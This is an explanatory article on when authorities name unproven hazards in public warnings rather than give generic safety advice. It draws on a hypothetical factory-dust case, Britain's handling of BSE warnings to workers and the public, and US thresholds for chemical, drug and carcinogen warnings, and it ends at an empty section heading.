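# Specific and generic public warnings about unproven hazards

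## What makes a warning specific or generic

A public warning is a message in which an authority, such as a health ministry, a workplace inspectorate or an aviation regulator, tells people about a danger so that they can protect themselves. Often the danger is certain, as with a flood or a fire. Sometimes officials have some evidence that a thing does harm, or can describe a plausible way in which it might, but cannot confirm that it does. Such a thing is a *suspected hazard*. In a *specific warning*, officials name the suspected hazard. In a *generic warning*, they give general safety advice or warn of a broad class of dangers without naming the suspected hazard. British officials faced this choice in the late 1980s over the cattle disease BSE, and governments and software companies face it today over security flaws and the risks of artificial intelligence.

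An invented case shows the choice at its simplest. In one hall of a factory, 30 people grind a mineral into powder. A factory inspector learns that four of them have a cough that will not go away, puts some of the grey dust from the machines under a microscope, and sees sharp splinters. That is all the evidence there is. Coughs have many causes, nobody has studied this mineral, and the inspector cannot show that the dust harms anyone's lungs. The inspector could post this notice at the door:

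> We suspect that the grey dust in the grinding hall harms the lungs. If you grind or clean there, you breathe it in. Four of the 30 grinders have a lasting cough, but we have not shown that the dust is the cause. Wear a fitted respirator, and wet the dust before you sweep it. (The Factory Inspectorate)

Or this one:

> Wear your mask.

The first notice is specific and the second generic, and their precautions also differ. Wetting the grey dust is a *targeted precaution*, a step that makes sense only against the suspected hazard. Wearing a mask is a *general precaution*, one that works against many airborne hazards whether or not the inspector is right about the dust.

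### Hazard, risk and suspicion

In everyday speech, "hazard" and "risk" mean much the same, but safety regulators distinguish them. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the HSA, gives the common definition of a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. *Risk* is the likelihood that a person exposed to the hazard comes to harm. In the regulator's example of water spilled in a room, a barrier across the door almost eliminates the risk, although the hazard remains.

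An authority can know that something is a hazard without knowing much about the risk it poses. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC (2019), grades the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer at all. It names cancer hazards even where the risk appears low, because exposure may be widespread and its level is unknown in many populations. To reflect this approach, the agency changed "carcinogenic risks" to "carcinogenic hazards" in the title of its long-running series of evaluations in 2019.

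Either of these can be uncertain, and so can the remedy. In *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021) distinguish uncertainty about whether there is a hazard, how high the risk is, and whether the protection is sufficient. The inspector faces the first kind, which communication researchers have studied least.

A storm forecaster knows that storms hurt people but is unsure whether one will arrive tonight. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* distinguishes future events, which nobody can know for certain, from present or past facts that people do not know but could find out. The inspector is unsure about a present fact, since the dust already either harms lungs or does not, and a good study could settle it. This makes the inspector's job harder in at least one way. A forecaster learns by morning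 whether the warning was right and has a track record after a thousand nights, while the inspector may wait decades for a single answer. A storm can also hit one town and miss the next, but if the dust is harmful, it is harmful in every factory that grinds the mineral, so a wrong guess by the inspectorate affects all of those factories at once.

### The parts of a warning

The long notice has five parts: the hazard (grey dust that may harm the lungs), who is exposed and how (grinders and cleaners, by breathing), the strength of the evidence (four coughs whose cause has not been shown), what to do, and who is giving the warning.

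Disaster specialists use a similar list. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings*, from the United Nations office for disaster risk, lists source, hazard and impacts, location, guidance, and time. Location is one way of telling people whether they are exposed. Time matters much more for a flood than for a dust that has been in the air for years. The list omits the strength of the evidence, presumably because people already know that floods are dangerous. US federal advice for chemical accidents comes closer to covering this. FEMA's *Response Communication Guidelines* advise officials to give the likelihood of the harm, to describe what they know and do not know without speculating, and to make clear when protective instructions are only precautionary.

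Real warnings often lack some of the disaster specialists' five elements. Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, coded 6,080 alerts that US authorities sent to mobile phones between 2012 and 2022, and found all five elements in only 8.5% of them. Olson, Walpole and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts*, showed 579 residents of Sacramento, California, an alert about a civil disturbance, a dam failure or a wildfire. For all three hazards, people understood the alert better and had a better attitude to the organisation behind it when the alert named the hazard and its signs.

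The most harmful omission seems to depend on the hazard. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026) removed one element at a time from alerts about a wildfire and a chemical release, and found that the same omission had different effects for the two hazards. Complete alerts can also differ in effectiveness. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on five hazards, including infectious disease and chemical releases. Complete alerts in a standard format produced more understanding, belief and confidence in one's ability to act than ordinary alerts, even those with nothing missing.

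All these experiments used familiar hazards. Readers already know, for example, that dam failures are dangerous. The results are therefore good evidence for naming a known hazard, but weaker evidence for naming one that officials only suspect.

Since an author can drop or blur any of the parts, specificity is a matter of degree. Between the two notices on the factory door lie several others:

| Form | What the inspector might write | What the workers have to guess |
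|---|---|---|
| Only the class of hazard | "Some materials in this factory may harm your health." | Which material, and so where to take care |
| A targeted precaution without the reason | "Wet the grey dust before you sweep it." | Why, and whether it still matters on a busy day |
| The hazard without any advice | "We suspect that the grey dust harms the lungs." | What to do about it |

By the definitions above, the first two are generic and the third is specific, but each has a weakness. Sutton's *Lessons on rumoring, style, and consistency from a haz-mat message* discusses a real case of the first form, an alert about a wildfire near a marijuana farm that mentioned "hazardous materials" without explaining them. Sutton remarks that a reader might guess that the material was the marijuana and the danger was a contact high.

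A warning that gives a precaution but no reason tends to reveal the suspected hazard anyway. Workers who have to wet the grey dust every evening will soon suspect the dust, and an inspector who hoped to keep the suspicion quiet will have started a rumour. IARC is a real example of the reverse, naming hazards without giving advice. It identifies and grades carcinogens but leaves recommendations on regulation and policy to governments. This works tolerably well when the readers are other agencies, whose job is to assess the risk and write the advice, but a factory grinder has no staff to do that.

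### Two ways to be wrong

A *false alarm* is a warning about a hazard that turns out not to exist or not to strike. A *missed warning* is a failure to name a hazard that turns out to be real. An inspector who names the dust as a hazard risks a false alarm, because the dust may be harmless. If the inspector writes only "Wear your mask" and the dust proves deadly, the notice is a missed warning, even though the masks may have protected some people.

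Weather services can count false alarms and missed events. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reproduces the US weather agency's two-by-two table, which sorts cases by whether a warning was issued and whether a tornado occurred. The four categories are hits, false alarms, missed events and all-clears. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

For suspected hazards, the same table takes longer to fill in, and some of it may never be filled. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that someone had criticized as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later science gave high confidence that the harm did not exist. Four cases met this standard: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 were real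 risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Because the study covered regulations rather than warnings, and drew its cases from complaints rather than a sample of all precautionary decisions, four in 88 is not the rate at which cautious officials err.

A false alarm can still be a good decision. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a fable from an online forum, a boy keeps reporting a small chance of a wolf. No wolf comes, so the villagers stop responding, and when one finally does come, it eats them. The boy was right to call each time because a wasted trip does so much less harm than a missed wolf. It takes a calculation to determine how much less, and at what probability the call stops being worthwhile.

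Asbestos is the real counterpart of the grey dust. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, begins in 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported injuries to asbestos workers' lungs and described the jagged, glass-like particles that a medical inspector had seen under the microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who said that everyone else from his old workroom was dead. A government inquiry heard about the patient in 1906 but left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. Britain introduced its first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, after a study found the lung disease asbestosis in a quarter of the 363 workers examined and in 66% of those with 20 years or more in the job.

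Not every historian accepts that this was negligence. According to *Too little too late*, there were only isolated references to the danger before the late 1920s, with no compelling medical evidence and no sustained call for regulation, and the charge of delay rests on hindsight. This is a fair defence of officials for not writing a law, but a weaker one for not putting up a notice. A short notice on a factory door could have presented Deane's observations as a suspicion, which would have needed no more evidence than she already had.

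### Who knows, and who believes

Deane's findings reached some people much sooner than others. The inspectors' annual reports circulated among policy-makers and politicians, and by 1918, Gee and Greenberg write, insurance companies in the United States and Canada knew enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers. This is *information asymmetry*, in which the authority or some group of insiders knows more about a hazard than the people exposed to it. Exposed people may know something about the hazard (Murray's patient had told him which room was the most dangerous), but they rarely have all the information. In the invented factory, a grinder knows about one or perhaps two coughs, while the inspector knows about four and has looked through the microscope.

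If the workers later find out how much the inspector knew, they may trust the next notice less. An authority's *credibility* is how far people believe and act on its next message, and it can lose credibility through either kind of error. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency system sent a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile, and officials took more than 30 minutes to correct it. The Canadian magazine Policy Options concluded that people will not listen even to an accurate warning from a source they consider unreliable.

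It is less clear how much false alarms reduce the credibility of warnings. Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false tornado alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. But Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked at deaths and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in an area's false-alarm ratio raised expected fatalities by between 12% and 29%. The evidence on deaths probably deserves more weight, since people do not always remember or report correctly what they did in a storm, although a comparison between areas can never rule out every other difference between them as an explanation.

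### The case for each notice

People who know what the inspector suspects can decide for themselves what to do about it. One grinder may ask for a transfer, while another who is two years from retirement may stay. They can also choose protection that suits the hazard. HSA warns that single-use dust masks do not seal reliably against the face, offer little if any real protection against small particles, and may give a false sense of security. A grinder who obeys "Wear your mask" by putting on a paper one may therefore be worse off than before, and has no way of knowing it because the notice doesn't mention fine dust. Telling workers early may also affect whether they trust the inspector later, since they will remember it if the dust proves harmful. The Sacramento experiment gives this some support, though it measured immediate opinions and not trust years later.

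The most obvious advantage of the short notice is that it frightens nobody, whereas naming the dust gives 30 people something to worry about, possibly for nothing. The evidence on fear is thin. Wiedemann and colleagues had 109 German students read either that mobile-phone radiation can cause headaches or that it is only likely to. The admission of doubt did not change their fear, which was low in both groups, but it raised their doubts about the experts' competence from about 4 to about 5 on a seven-point scale. Both groups read a text that named the radiation, so the experiment cannot show whether leaving a hazard unnamed spares people any fear. It does suggest that an authority seems less competent when it names a hazard and admits that it is unsure. An inspector who writes only "Wear your mask" avoids this problem, because the advice can hardly turn out to be wrong, and there is nothing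 to retract if the grey dust is harmless. The advice may even work when the inspector has suspected the wrong thing. If the coughs come from mould in the ventilation, the workers wearing masks have at least some protection, while those who have only been wetting the grey dust have none.

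## How British workers and the public were warned about BSE

From 1988 British officials had to choose between specific and generic warnings about BSE, a cattle disease not yet shown to harm people. They gave some workers a warning that named the disease, gave others ordinary hygiene advice, and told the public that beef was safe. BSE was later found to kill people, and a public inquiry examined the officials' files, so there is an unusually full record of who told whom, and when.

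### The disease and the Southwood Report

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) is a fatal disease that leaves the brains of cattle full of microscopic holes. Pathologists first recognised it in November 1986, though the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, dates the first cases to about April 1985. According to the Health Foundation, a British health charity, investigators had concluded by 1987 that cattle caught it from meat and bone meal, a feed made from the carcasses of other animals. Most scientists now think the cause is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes healthy proteins misfold too. Ordinary cooking does not destroy the prion.

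Nobody in 1988 knew whether people could catch BSE. The main reason for optimism was that sheep had carried scrapie, a similar brain disease, for some two centuries without any sign that it harmed the people who ate them. But diseases of this family incubate for years, sometimes decades, so the main worry was that human cases would not have appeared by 1988 even if people could catch BSE.

Officials at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) were wondering in 1987 whether cattle with symptoms of BSE were fit to eat. The Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, did not hear of the disease until March 1988. He convened a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, which recommended the slaughter of cattle showing signs of BSE. In its report of February 1989, the working party judged it most unlikely that BSE would have any implications for human health, but added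 that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

People soon stopped quoting that second sentence. The BSE Inquiry (2000) found that for years people cited the Southwood Report as if it had scientifically shown that the risk was remote, when the working party had offered a provisional opinion. The report dealt with cattle that were visibly ill, but Driver (2000), in *BSE*, reported that the Inquiry criticised the working party for leaving out the food risk from animals that were incubating the disease and still looked healthy.

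The government set up the Inquiry in January 1998 under a judge, Sir Nicholas Phillips. When it reported in October 2000, more than 80 people had died or were dying of variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), which people catch from BSE. CJD is a rare and fatal human brain disease that mostly affects older people, but the variant, which doctors identified in 1996, struck mostly the young.

### Warnings at work

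Slaughtermen, vets and laboratory staff handled the brains and spinal cords of cattle every day, and by March 1989 several employees' organisations had asked MAFF about the risk. A junior agriculture minister, Donald Thompson, told Parliament that the evidence pointed to a remote risk to human health, and that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, was considering whether any extra guidelines were necessary (Hansard, 1989). In May, an employment minister said that HSE's field staff could give advice when necessary (Hansard, 1989). HSE had also set up a task force on occupational *zoonoses*, the diseases that people can catch from animals.

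MAFF had by then already advised its own staff. The full sequence, most of it from the Inquiry's chronology, runs as follows:

| Date | Who received the advice | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | MAFF's own staff | Advice on BSE |
| December 1989 | Workers exposed to animal diseases in general | A sheet on zoonoses that mentioned BSE in passing, with a line that there was no evidence of transmission to humans |
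| March 1990 | Abattoir workers | Precautions against a "remote risk" of catching BSE from carcasses |
| December 1992 | Schools in England | Advice not to dissect cows' eyes |
| 1994 | Laboratory and post-mortem workers | Special containment, safety equipment and decontamination for all work with BSE |
| August 1996 | Other occupations | High standards of hygiene at work |

The December 1989 sheet is hard to classify. It named BSE, which technically makes it a specific warning, but it worked as a generic one because BSE was one item in a document about animal diseases in general. A slaughterman looking for information about BSE would have learned mainly that there was no evidence that it harmed people. This was arguably less useful than not mentioning BSE, because a reader who found nothing about the disease might have asked about it.

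The abattoir guidance three months later was specific. HSE wrote it, the Department of Health and MAFF endorsed it, and a trade body, the British Meat Manufacturing Association, published it, according to Hansard (1996). MAFF had advised its own staff 20 months before this guidance reached the workers who stood beside them on the slaughter line. In January 1990 officials disagreed over what to do about farmers, and general guidance for occupations outside laboratories and post-mortem rooms did not appear until August 1996, five months after the government had announced that BSE had probably infected people.

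In February 1990 a government vet named Hutchins visited slaughterhouses to watch how they removed brains. One method used a mixture of water and air to force the tissue out of the unopened skull. Hutchins saw considerable spray, and reported that the operator and everything nearby would become contaminated. The danger to abattoir workers was easy to picture, and a warning about that one machine could have been only a few sentences long.

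The BSE Inquiry blamed slow bureaucratic process and a habit of sending outside experts questions that government could have settled faster itself. It also criticised officials for letting the effort to perfect workplace guidance displace a prompt *interim warning*, a short early message marked as subject to change. The laboratory guidance, for example, was thorough but took until 1994, by which time some of its readers had been handling infected tissue for most of a decade.

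These dates don't show that anyone left BSE out of a document, or played it down, to keep workers calm, because a slow committee could have produced the same dates. It is also unclear whether the delay hurt anyone. In March 1996 ministers told Parliament that nobody had identified a case of transmission at work. This is weak reassurance, since they were speaking eight days after the announcement of a disease that incubates for years. But without a count of victims, the case for earlier workplace warnings has to rest on what officials suspected at the time.

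There is also a little evidence of how people responded to the specific guidance. In December 1994 an MP asked how many representations the health department had received about the human risk from BSE since publishing the laboratory guidance, and the answer was one letter (Hansard, 1994). Technical guidance for specialists is unlikely to cause a panic anyway, so this is some evidence of how laboratories and hospitals reacted, but not much evidence of how the public did.

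### Cows' eyes in the classroom

Schoolchildren in Britain used to dissect cows' eyes in biology lessons. The optic nerve, behind the eye, is nervous tissue, the kind that worried people about BSE. Somebody first raised this concern with officials in 1988 or 1989. The teachers' newspaper TES reported that the Inquiry did not criticise any department for not acting then, when the risk did not seem so great. The Inquiry did criticise the two years of delay that followed.

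During those two years teachers had only general advice. The Association for Science Education's *The dissection of bulls' eyes and BSE* (1990) told them that dissection should present no risk if they followed normal hygiene. Pupils should wash their hands, keep them away from their mouths and cover any cuts with a waterproof dressing. The note referred teachers to a chapter in an existing safety handbook, but said that the chapter did not mention BSE. The advice has lasted well, since the association checked in 2016 that it was still valid.

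The official warning finally reached English schools in December 1992. It is a good model of how to name an unproven hazard because it gave the hazard, the route of exposure, the strength of the evidence, the advice and the reason for it in a few lines. It stated that there was no evidence that BSE could pass to humans, then explained that the eye contains a good deal of nervous tissue and that experts saw a "remote theoretical risk" in dissecting it. Schools would do best to avoid this, it advised, particularly since they could use anatomical models instead. Scottish officials issued their guidance in just over a month, while England took two years. The difficulty of the science cannot explain England's delay, because the science was the same in both countries.

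The warning seems to have caused no alarm. ASE's *Bovine eyeball dissection* (1993), a teacher's letter, says that schools had apparently received it without comment, though this is only one reader's impression. The teacher accepted the expert advice and promised to avoid cows' eyes until BSE was gone, then pointed out that schools could dissect sheep's eyes "without risk".

This is a small instance of *implied safety*, the inference that whatever a specific warning does not mention is safe. The 1992 warning covered only cattle, and the letter-writer, a careful reader, inferred that sheep were safe. In September 1996 MAFF introduced precautionary controls on sheep and goat heads, which in effect stopped schools from using sheep's eyes as well. Times Higher Education reported that teachers had to treat their pickled and frozen sheep's eyes as clinical waste. The letter-writer may still have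 been right about the sheep.

### The offal ban and the people who enforced it

The main protection for people who ate beef was a ban on *specified bovine offal*, the parts of cattle most likely to carry the disease, such as the brain and spinal cord. The government announced the ban in June 1989 and brought it into force on 13 November. It went further than Southwood had recommended because it covered cattle that looked healthy, in case some were incubating BSE. For slaughterhouse workers, the ban was a targeted precaution, and how well it worked depended largely on whether they understood the reason for it.

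MAFF consulted on the draft rules over the summer, and several respondents pointed out a gap concerning *mechanically recovered meat*. This is the meat that machines strip from bones after butchering, and when the bone is a spine, it may include some of the spinal cord. The BSE Inquiry's *Monitoring and Enforcement of the SBO Regulations* (1999), a working draft published for correction, describes a meeting of officials on 27 September 1989. According to MAFF's note of the meeting, the ban was already a measure of "extreme prudence", the amount of nervous tissue in such meat would be minimal, and no action was necessary. According to a separate note by Northern Ireland's chief vet, a Mr Martin, the officials recognised the possible danger, and someone remarked that the plan was illogical and that they might easily have to concede that materials outside the ban were dangerous too. Martin's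 note also records that "It was agreed not to raise it."

Martin later told the Inquiry that the two notes meant the same thing, and that the officials had thought the risk completely negligible and had needed to draw a line somewhere. This is believable, since any precaution against an unproven hazard will leave out some slightly smaller risk. But Martin's own note records a second consideration, which was what they would have to admit about other materials if they made an admission about one.

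The same worry came up again in January 1990, when a district council complained that slaughterhouses were splitting cattle skulls in ways that smeared brain onto the cheek meat. A MAFF official advised that the ban was only precautionary, that the risk to humans from BSE was remote, and that the risk from a trace of brain on a cheek must therefore be almost negligible. Another official suggested meeting environmental health officers to "defuse the situation". The minister, John Gummer, asked why the rules could not simply require workers to remove the cheek meat first. Mr Andrews, MAFF's most senior civil servant, replied that this would probably just shift the argument from splitting heads to splitting spines.

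The council still made some progress. Its complaint had identified the tissue, the tool and the cut, which gave officials something they could fix. Gummer agreed to consult an outside expert, who recommended in March that workers remove the meat before cutting into the skull. By 4 April, less than three months after the council's MP wrote to the minister, MAFF had drafted guidance that followed this advice where practicable.

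Most slaughterhouse workers had no such clear picture. The BSE Inquiry concluded that the government had taken measures in case BSE could kill people, but had not communicated that possibility to the public or to the people carrying out and enforcing the measures. At a hearing covered by The Independent, Phillips told Stephen Dorrell, who had been health secretary in 1996, that those who knew the subject had attached more and more importance to the offal ban as evidence mounted that BSE might infect people. Yet neither the industry nor ministers, he said, had given the Inquiry any evidence that anyone had told slaughterhouses that the risk might be higher and that removing the offal was crucial.

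The best argument for naming a suspected hazard is probably that it affects what people do, not just how they feel. A slaughterhouse worker at the end of a shift will take more trouble over a spinal cord if he believes that it might kill someone. But the ban had other problems, which weaken this argument. The saws that split carcasses often shredded the spinal cord, and better-informed workers would still have had to use them. Some environmental health departments received the rules only after they had come into force, and officials decided that it was too late to seek extra money for local authorities in the first two financial years. Inspectors could not easily tell whether a calf was over six months old, and so whether the ban applied to it.

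Sir Kenneth Calman, who succeeded Acheson as Chief Medical Officer, told the Inquiry, as a comparison, that drug regulators had reviewed medicines containing bovine material in 1988 and 1989 and made sure that the material came from outside Britain, and that the companies had made the change very fast, as the health service magazine HSJ reported. The drug companies had far fewer sites and could buy their ingredients abroad, which a slaughterhouse could not, so their speed may not have been due only to a better understanding of the danger.

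### The campaign of reassurance

Officials considered the risk of causing alarm from the start. In 1987 the head of MAFF's animal health division, J. C. Suich, advised a minister that publicity could worry other countries and lead them to ban imports of British cattle, semen and embryos. Until more was known, he recommended only trying to keep publicity "well-informed and not unduly alarmist", according to The Herald's *Officials feared public alarm about BSE*. The memo concerned publicity about a new cattle disease and is not evidence of the motive for every later decision about workers or food.

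The Inquiry's own judgement on motives was fairly mild. Its chapter on human health, available in Japanese translation as ALIC's *人間の健康の保護*, describes a constant fear among MAFF's officials and ministers that an irrational public reaction would damage farming. The fear led them to present information in ways that would not cause alarm, and sometimes to release it late, but not to hide it. Once they had taken the precautions they thought necessary, they were desperate to assure the public that no risk remained.

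In May 1990 a pet cat died of a disease like BSE, which suggested that the infection could cross into new species. Gummer fed his small daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras, and Acheson announced that everyone could safely eat beef. According to The Independent, Acheson later admitted to the BSE Inquiry that he had made errors in trying to calm public fears that year. The Inquiry's *Public Pronouncements by the CMO on the human health implications of BSE* (1999) examines Calman's statements on the subject from March 1993 and June 1994.

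Calman told the Inquiry that he had never ruled out BSE passing to humans, and that his assurances that beef was safe had assumed proper enforcement of the offal ban. Farmers Weekly's *Safe beef `did not mean zero risk* also reports him saying that he was shocked to learn of breaches and had clashed with MAFF over the wording of a statement about them. A doctor may well use "safe" to mean that the remaining risk is small enough to accept as long as everyone does their job, but someone buying mince has no reason to assume those conditions.

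On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told the House of Commons that scientists had found a new form of CJD in ten people, and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989. The BSE Inquiry found that the public felt betrayed and stopped trusting what the government told them about risk. It concluded that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote. But they had been so preoccupied with preventing an overreaction that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which the Inquiry judged a mistake. Sir Graham Hart, the health department's former top civil servant, went further in the government's defence, telling the Inquiry that he did not think anybody had tried to gloss over the risk.

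The Inquiry judged these assurances when more than 80 victims were known. Had BSE been harmless to people, the same assurances would have proved correct, and nobody would have spent nearly three years investigating them. The criticism that officials underrated the risk therefore depends largely on how things turned out, but the criticism that they overstated their certainty does not. Southwood's group had told them in 1989 that its judgement might be wrong, and they already had a ban in place that made sense only if it might be. Officials could have said in 1990, "We think this is unlikely to hurt you, and we are taking out the brain and spinal cord in case we are wrong," and that would have been true whatever the science later showed.

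An official who had switched from reassuring the public to repeating the more frightening forecasts of the late 1990s would have been wrong again. Variant CJD has killed fewer than 200 people in Britain, far fewer than the statistical models predicted, as Personnel Today notes, and nobody has identified a new case since 2016, according to the Infected Blood Inquiry. Health authorities did later have to decide whether to notify people who might have been exposed through blood or surgery.

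The loss of trust is harder to measure than the Inquiry's confident language suggests. One possible measure is beef sales, which the trade publication Just Food later reported were above their level before BSE. By then, the controls had led to the slaughter of 4.6 million cattle. People may have gone back to beef because they trusted the government again, because they could see that it had destroyed the animals most likely to be infected, or because beef was cheap. Sales figures cannot distinguish between these reasons, and people may buy beef without believing anything ministers say about it.

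### Openness, and the test of lamb

The BSE Inquiry concluded that a government needs trust to be credible, and earns it only by being open, including about uncertainty. It said officials should not play down a precaution just because the risk is unproven, and should trust the public to respond rationally. The Health Foundation summarises the practical lessons as taking reasonable precautions even when a risk to humans seems unlikely, and being transparent about the risk.

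The Inquiry cited the investigation of possible BSE in sheep as evidence that the public could cope with open discussion of an unproven risk. Farmers had fed some sheep the same meat and bone meal as cattle, so sheep might have caught BSE, and scrapie might be masking it. By 2000 the authorities were investigating this publicly, and as far as the Inquiry understood, the publicity had not caused a boycott of lamb.

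Much had changed between the two episodes, although both involved an ordinary meat and the same suspected disease. By 2000 there were controls on sheep's heads, nobody had traced a human case to lamb, and the public had lived with BSE for more than a decade. If officials had announced in 1988 that beef might carry a fatal brain disease, they would have been talking to people who had never heard of it. The suspicion about sheep also did some harm. Times Higher Education's *Sheep may safely gaze* mentions that some countries had called for a ban on British lamb, the kind of reaction Suich had feared for cattle in 1987.

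That article blamed the earlier reassurance. For years government spokespeople had said that BSE was scrapie in cattle, caught from sheep offal in their feed, and that people would not catch it from cows because they did not catch scrapie from sheep. When people did catch BSE, anyone who had believed this explanation had reason to worry about sheep as well.

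## How much evidence to require before naming a hazard

The officials who dealt with BSE argued over each warning as it came up. A regulator can instead set an *evidence threshold*, the strength of evidence required before anyone names a hazard. These thresholds vary widely. In the United States, a handful of illness reports can put a drug on a public list of possible dangers, while a compulsory cancer warning on a packet of crisps needs something close to scientific consensus. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in who reads the warning and who has to print it, rather than from disagreement about science.

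### Chemicals at work

American workers learn about dangerous chemicals through the Hazard Communication Standard, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1983. Under the original rule, one positive study was enough to establish a health hazard if it followed accepted scientific principles and its result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. A manufacturer could mention contrary studies, but it still had to report the hazard.

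OSHA later aligned the standard with the United Nations system for classifying and labelling chemicals, an aim stated in the opening paragraph of the current text, eCFR's *Hazard communication*. Manufacturers now consider positive and negative results together in a *weight-of-evidence* judgement. The appendix on health hazards, OSHA's *1910.1200 App A*, generally gives good human data precedence over other data, but cautions that even well-designed human studies may have too few subjects.

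The change is smaller than it sounds, because positive effects that fit the criteria still normally justify classification. OSHA has also kept a softer version of the old test, which required manufacturers to name a hazard on the basis of one good study. A single sound study now "may justify classification" if its results are statistically and biologically significant.

That matters because manufacturers and importers themselves classify the chemicals they sell. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *29 CFR 1910.1200*, employers then have to pass the information on to their workers through labels, safety data sheets and training. As a check, OSHA's inspection directive, which the company ILPI reproduces online, allows regional staff to refer a case to OSHA's own scientists when an inspector finds data indicating a hazard that the manufacturer has not classified, or when two manufacturers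 have classified the same chemical differently. The old one-study test was crude, but it left less room for two companies to reach different conclusions from the same studies.

Neither version would help the factory inspector with the grey dust. The standard doesn't require anyone to test a chemical, and nobody has studied this mineral. Four of 30 grinders coughing doesn't count as a study either, because there is no comparison group to show how many would have been coughing anyway. Lucy Deane's early observations of asbestos workers would not have counted for the same reason. A threshold that counts studies works well for chemicals that scientists have already examined, but it can prevent warnings about others just because they haven't been researched.

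### Medicines

The US drug labelling regulation, 21 CFR 201.57, requires a company to add a warning about a serious hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, even if no one has proved that the drug is the cause. The threshold does not depend on the number of studies.

On the same label, the test is stricter for contraindications, the situations in which patients should not take the drug at all. That section is only for known hazards. The test is looser for the list of adverse reactions, which can include any event that there is some basis to believe the drug caused. The label's main readers are doctors and pharmacists, who can be expected to know that a listed adverse reaction carries less weight than a warning.

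People can disagree about what is "reasonable", as they did in 2025 when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, moved to add a disputed link with autism to the label of the painkiller acetaminophen. They also disagree about whether a company may warn when its evidence falls short of the test. The FDA (2008) confirmed in its label-change rule that a company may add or strengthen a warning before the agency has approved the new text, but only to reflect newly acquired information, and only with sufficient evidence of a causal association. The consumer group Public Citizen had objected to the proposed rule because it might delay label changes that give doctors and patients early warning of a hazard. It argued that the test for when a company *must* warn did not have to be the test for when it *may*.

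Any warning system can usefully distinguish between when a company may warn of a hazard and when it must. If both require the same evidence, the company has to stay silent until that evidence exists and has to speak once it does. A lower threshold for optional warnings would let a cautious company warn early. The counterargument is that companies fear lawsuits and, if free to warn as they choose, might fill their labels with every rumoured side effect. A patient who gives up a useful drug because of a groundless warning is also harmed.

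The FDA has a separate public list for weaker suspicions. It keeps a database of reports from doctors, patients and companies about illnesses in people who were taking a drug. Each report shows only that somebody took the drug and fell ill. *Communicating dermatologic drug safety*, a 2026 comparison of American and British reporting systems, counts 4,793 American reports on dapsone, a drug used in dermatology, between 1969 and June 2026, about three-quarters of them from health professionals and about a fifth from consumers. When reports about a drug form a worrying pattern, the FDA adds the drug and the possible harm to its list of potential safety signals. It does this before reaching any finding, and tells readers that a listing does not mean the drug causes the harm.

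In a 2022 cross-sectional study in the BMJ, Dhodapkar and colleagues examined what happened to the signals listed from 2008 to 2019. Most of those the FDA had finished reviewing had led to some regulatory action, usually a label change. This suggests that the list is based on more than rumour, but it does not show that most of the suspicions were correct. The FDA can change a label on reasonable evidence, and a drug may carry a warning for years without anyone establishing whether it causes the harm.

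### What IARC's groups measure

IARC, the cancer agency, sorts the agents it reviews into four groups. It chooses agents that people are exposed to and that may cause cancer, based on some evidence or suspicion, so it can review a hazard well before there is proof.

| Group | What IARC calls it | Example | Evidence behind the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Asbestos | Sufficient in humans |
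| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Glyphosate, a weedkiller | Limited in humans, sufficient in animals |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Aspartame, a sweetener | Limited in humans |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Coffee | Inadequate |

"Limited" evidence in humans means, roughly, that researchers have seen a link and think it could be causal, but cannot rule out chance or some other explanation. Group 3 means that the evidence is too weak to classify the agent, which is different from finding it safe.

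IARC grades the strength of the evidence that an agent causes cancer, not the size of the risk. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence against each is strong, although smoking causes far more cancer. An agent in Group 2B could turn out to be more potent than one in Group 1 if scientists have not studied it enough.

Aspartame shows how easily people can confuse the two scales. In July 2023, IARC and JECFA, an expert committee on food additives, reported on the sweetener on the same day. IARC placed it in Group 2B, while JECFA kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight, according to the joint press release, IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023). For a 70 kg person, that is 2,800 mg a day, or about nine cans of a diet drink containing 300 mg each. FoodNavigator's *WHO classes aspartame ‘possibly carcinogenic’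 but safe to consume within daily intake* (2023) reported that JECFA had found no convincing evidence of harm within that limit.

The two answers are compatible because IARC and JECFA addressed different questions. Ireland's food regulator explained in FSAI's *Aspartame* (2023) that IARC had assessed the strength of the evidence that aspartame could cause cancer, while JECFA had assessed the risk to the public from its use in food. Someone deciding whether to finish a can of diet cola needs JECFA's answer. But "possibly carcinogenic" makes a better headline, and a reader who sees only those words doesn't learn how much aspartame would be a concern.

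### Warnings that companies have to print

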